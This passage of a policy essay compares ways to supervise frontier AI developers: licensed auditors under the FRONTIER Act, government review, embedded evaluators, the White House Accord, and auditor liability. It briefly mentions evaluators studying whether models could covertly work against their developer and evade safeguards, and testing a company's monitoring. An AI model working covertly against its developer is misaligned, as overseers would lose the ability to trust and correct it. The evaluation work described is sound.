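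The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite found that Australian nursing homes improved after visits from inspectors who criticised failures but treated managers with respect, and got worse after visits from hostile ones. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition regulator and found only limited support for the theory. In the Netherlands, Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk found that food safety inspectors disagreed about when to be strict and that businesses often misread the style an inspector was trying to use. Regulators can standardise fines more easily than the way inspectors treat businesses.

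#### The same eight firms every year

These studies looked at hundreds of firms or more, whereas an AI regulator would deal repeatedly with perhaps eight developers. Repeated contact should help in one way, since a firm has more reason to cooperate with an official it will meet again. But Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. An official who threatens a developer may soon need its engineers to explain a new kind of attack, and may hope to work there one day.

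Escalation also depends on a credible threat of the severest sanction, at the top of the pyramid. A developer that thinks it is too important to shut down has less reason to take the first warning seriously. There are also so few firms that each decision sets a precedent for all the others, so a developer's lawyers may fight a warning letter as hard as they would fight a fine.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed countering regulatory capture by giving public-interest groups access to what the regulator sees, a place in negotiations, and the power to sue if the regulator did not. AI incident reports are too sensitive to share with such groups, but state attorneys general who opted in under the FRONTIER Act could fill part of this role.

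The bill also lacks the middle levels of the enforcement pyramid. After a licensed auditor recommends a repair, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response, but the U.S. House text does not expressly require it to make the repair. The auditor can tell the government that the response is inadequate, but the Secretary of Commerce can restrict the model only if the catastrophic risk is "imminent". The Attorney General could go to court if the refusal also broke the minimum rules for safety frameworks. For other serious but slower dangers, Congress should add a power to order a specific repair by a deadline.

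### Four ways to watch a developer

| Arrangement | Who watches | What they can compel | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private auditors (FRONTIER Act, a bill) | An auditor that the developer chooses and the Commerce Department licenses | Access to documents, staff and systems; a written reply to recommendations | Fines of up to $1 million a day for the developer; loss of licence for the auditor |
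| Mandatory government review (a proposal) | Government testers | Whatever the law allows, perhaps including a delay to release | Fines or a blocked release, if the law provides for them |
| Embedded outside evaluators (voluntary) | Evaluators that the developer invites in | Only what their contract gives them | The evaluator can complain publicly or leave |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The company's own staff and board, and an outside auditor it selects | Nothing | No penalty in the accord |

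All four depend on tests that are still unreliable. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings tested. Better legal powers would give a supervisor more to examine, but would not make the tests more reliable.

The licensed auditors' main advantage is their link to government authority. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments, including after an incident. The main weakness is that the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

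#### Government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has urged mandatory government review of models. Government testers would not depend on developers' fees, and they could compare models from several companies. But they would need a large budget, and a review that held up a release would pressure them to finish. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the US Food and Drug Administration's deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the agency disputed the data. A review tied to release would also miss models that developers use only internally.

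The United States has so far tried only voluntary review. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute test their models, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes. In the EU, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before selling a model.

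The FRONTIER Act could hinder a stronger American system. It would let federal officials limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders, unless another law expressly referred to the section on those orders. Anyone drafting a review law would need to include that reference.

#### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

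- Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine whether models behave as intended, for gaps.
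- Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is real access, but less than an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

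Apollo has a team of six and four months for the job. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

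Employees may not want to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. California's whistleblower rules would probably not cover a warning given to an embedded evaluator. A legislature that wants embedded evaluation to work should extend them to do so.

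The best evidence of what deep access can achieve comes from Anthropic, where METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

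An outside body had publicly contradicted a developer, which is the purpose of supervision. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. His worry about publication is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could have read a licensed auditor's full report.

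McCandlish also said that METR's work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, so the assessment does not show that Anthropic has kept the pledge. METR also could not have forced the company to act on its findings. METR accepts no payment, but it depends on developers for access.

A developer could make its pledge more binding by writing it into its published safety framework, which SB 53 would then oblige it to follow. It could later remove the pledge, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

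#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

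OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the accord is connected to at least some real work. The assessments seem much closer to meeting the accord, which asks only for an outside evaluator, than to meeting Altman's promise of employee-like access. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027.

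Earlier voluntary schemes give some idea of what to expect. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported that a year later they were doing more to test their models for flaws, but that Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University could not tell whether they would have done so without the commitments. In the chemical industry, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that companies in a voluntary safety programme without penalties reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it.

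Voluntary promises can work better when a regulator is watching. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if they and their competitors faced frequent inspections, and less likely if they had poor records. The accord has no inspectors, which is a good reason to add it to supervision rather than replace supervision with it.

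### Should victims be able to sue auditors?

Lawsuits are a third way to make auditors careful, alongside sanctions and supervision. The June draft would have made licensed auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. The July bill keeps this immunity but limits it to losses from catastrophic risks and adds an exception for wilful misconduct.

The exception is narrow. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. Under that definition, the auditor must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and despite an obvious risk that made harm highly probable. A victim could not demand the auditor's files until the auditor had had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case. The exception covers only death and serious physical injury, so a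 company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor. Even the developer might be unable to sue its own auditor for breach of contract over such a loss.

Supporters of a liability shield argue that it brings auditors into the market. Suppose an audit earns $500,000 in fees, and one audit in 10,000 misses a flaw that leads to a $1 billion claim. The expected cost is $100,000 per audit, or a fifth of the fee, and one claim would destroy most firms. Large accounting firms would probably be the most reluctant to enter because they have the most to lose, while a small firm with too few assets to pay a judgment has less to fear.

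Research on financial auditors mostly points against the other argument, which is that fear of lawsuits makes auditors less candid. The argument is plausible, because an auditor that fears a lawsuit may let its lawyers remove anything a victim could quote. But auditors mainly get sued for staying silent, so the threat of a lawsuit encourages them to speak. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue auditors over securities fraud. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan looked at companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were less likely to have warned about the danger after the change than before it. Divya Anantharaman, Jeffrey Pittman and Nader Wans later found that auditors gave more warnings to struggling companies in states where outsiders could sue auditors more easily.

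AI auditors would face claims from people with injuries rather than investors with losses, so the effect could be weaker or stronger. But the evidence that a shield makes auditors less careful is better than the evidence that it makes them more candid. The entry argument is more convincing, and a cap on damages would address most of it. Germany limits an auditor's liability for a careless audit of a listed company to €16 million, but sets no limit for gross negligence. Under a similar rule for AI, an auditor could buy insurance against honest mistakes, while one that faked its tests would still face the full claim. The FRONTIER Act's unlicensed compliance auditors would have no protection, and it is hard to see why the two groups should be treated so differently.

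### How severe penalties can make audits worse

Even honest auditors change their behaviour when a mistake could ruin them. People worry most about three side effects of such severe sanctions, but only two have much evidence behind them.

**Defensive findings.** An auditor can protect itself by warning too often. When a financial auditor doubts that a company will survive the next year, it must say so in its report. Steven Kaplan and David Williams found that auditors were more likely to give this warning when they faced a higher risk of lawsuits, and that giving it made a lawsuit less likely. Most companies that receive the warning survive the year, but a company with a 30% chance of failing still deserves one, so it is hard to tell caution from self-protection. The FRONTIER Act's plan to cancel licences over unsafe models would give AI auditors the same incentive to warn too often.

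After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced inspections and tougher penalties, more than 600 small American audit firms stopped auditing listed companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that the firms that left had been worse than those that stayed, and that their clients got better audits afterwards, so some departures are welcome. In AI auditing, however, strict penalties might drive out the best testers first, because they can move to developers. This is conjecture, but there are only a few qualified AI auditors, so losing even two good ones would matter.

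An auditor that fears punishment for a wrong answer may avoid giving a clear one. It might write that a developer's safeguards "appear broadly consistent with emerging practice", which nobody could prove false. This effect is mostly conjecture. Financial audits offer little chance to test it, because their reports use standard wording for the main conclusion. AI audit reports have no such wording yet. A regulator could require the auditor to answer each main question with "yes", "no" or "could not tell", and to give its reasons. It should punish an auditor for claiming to have checked something it had not, but never for an honest "could not tell".
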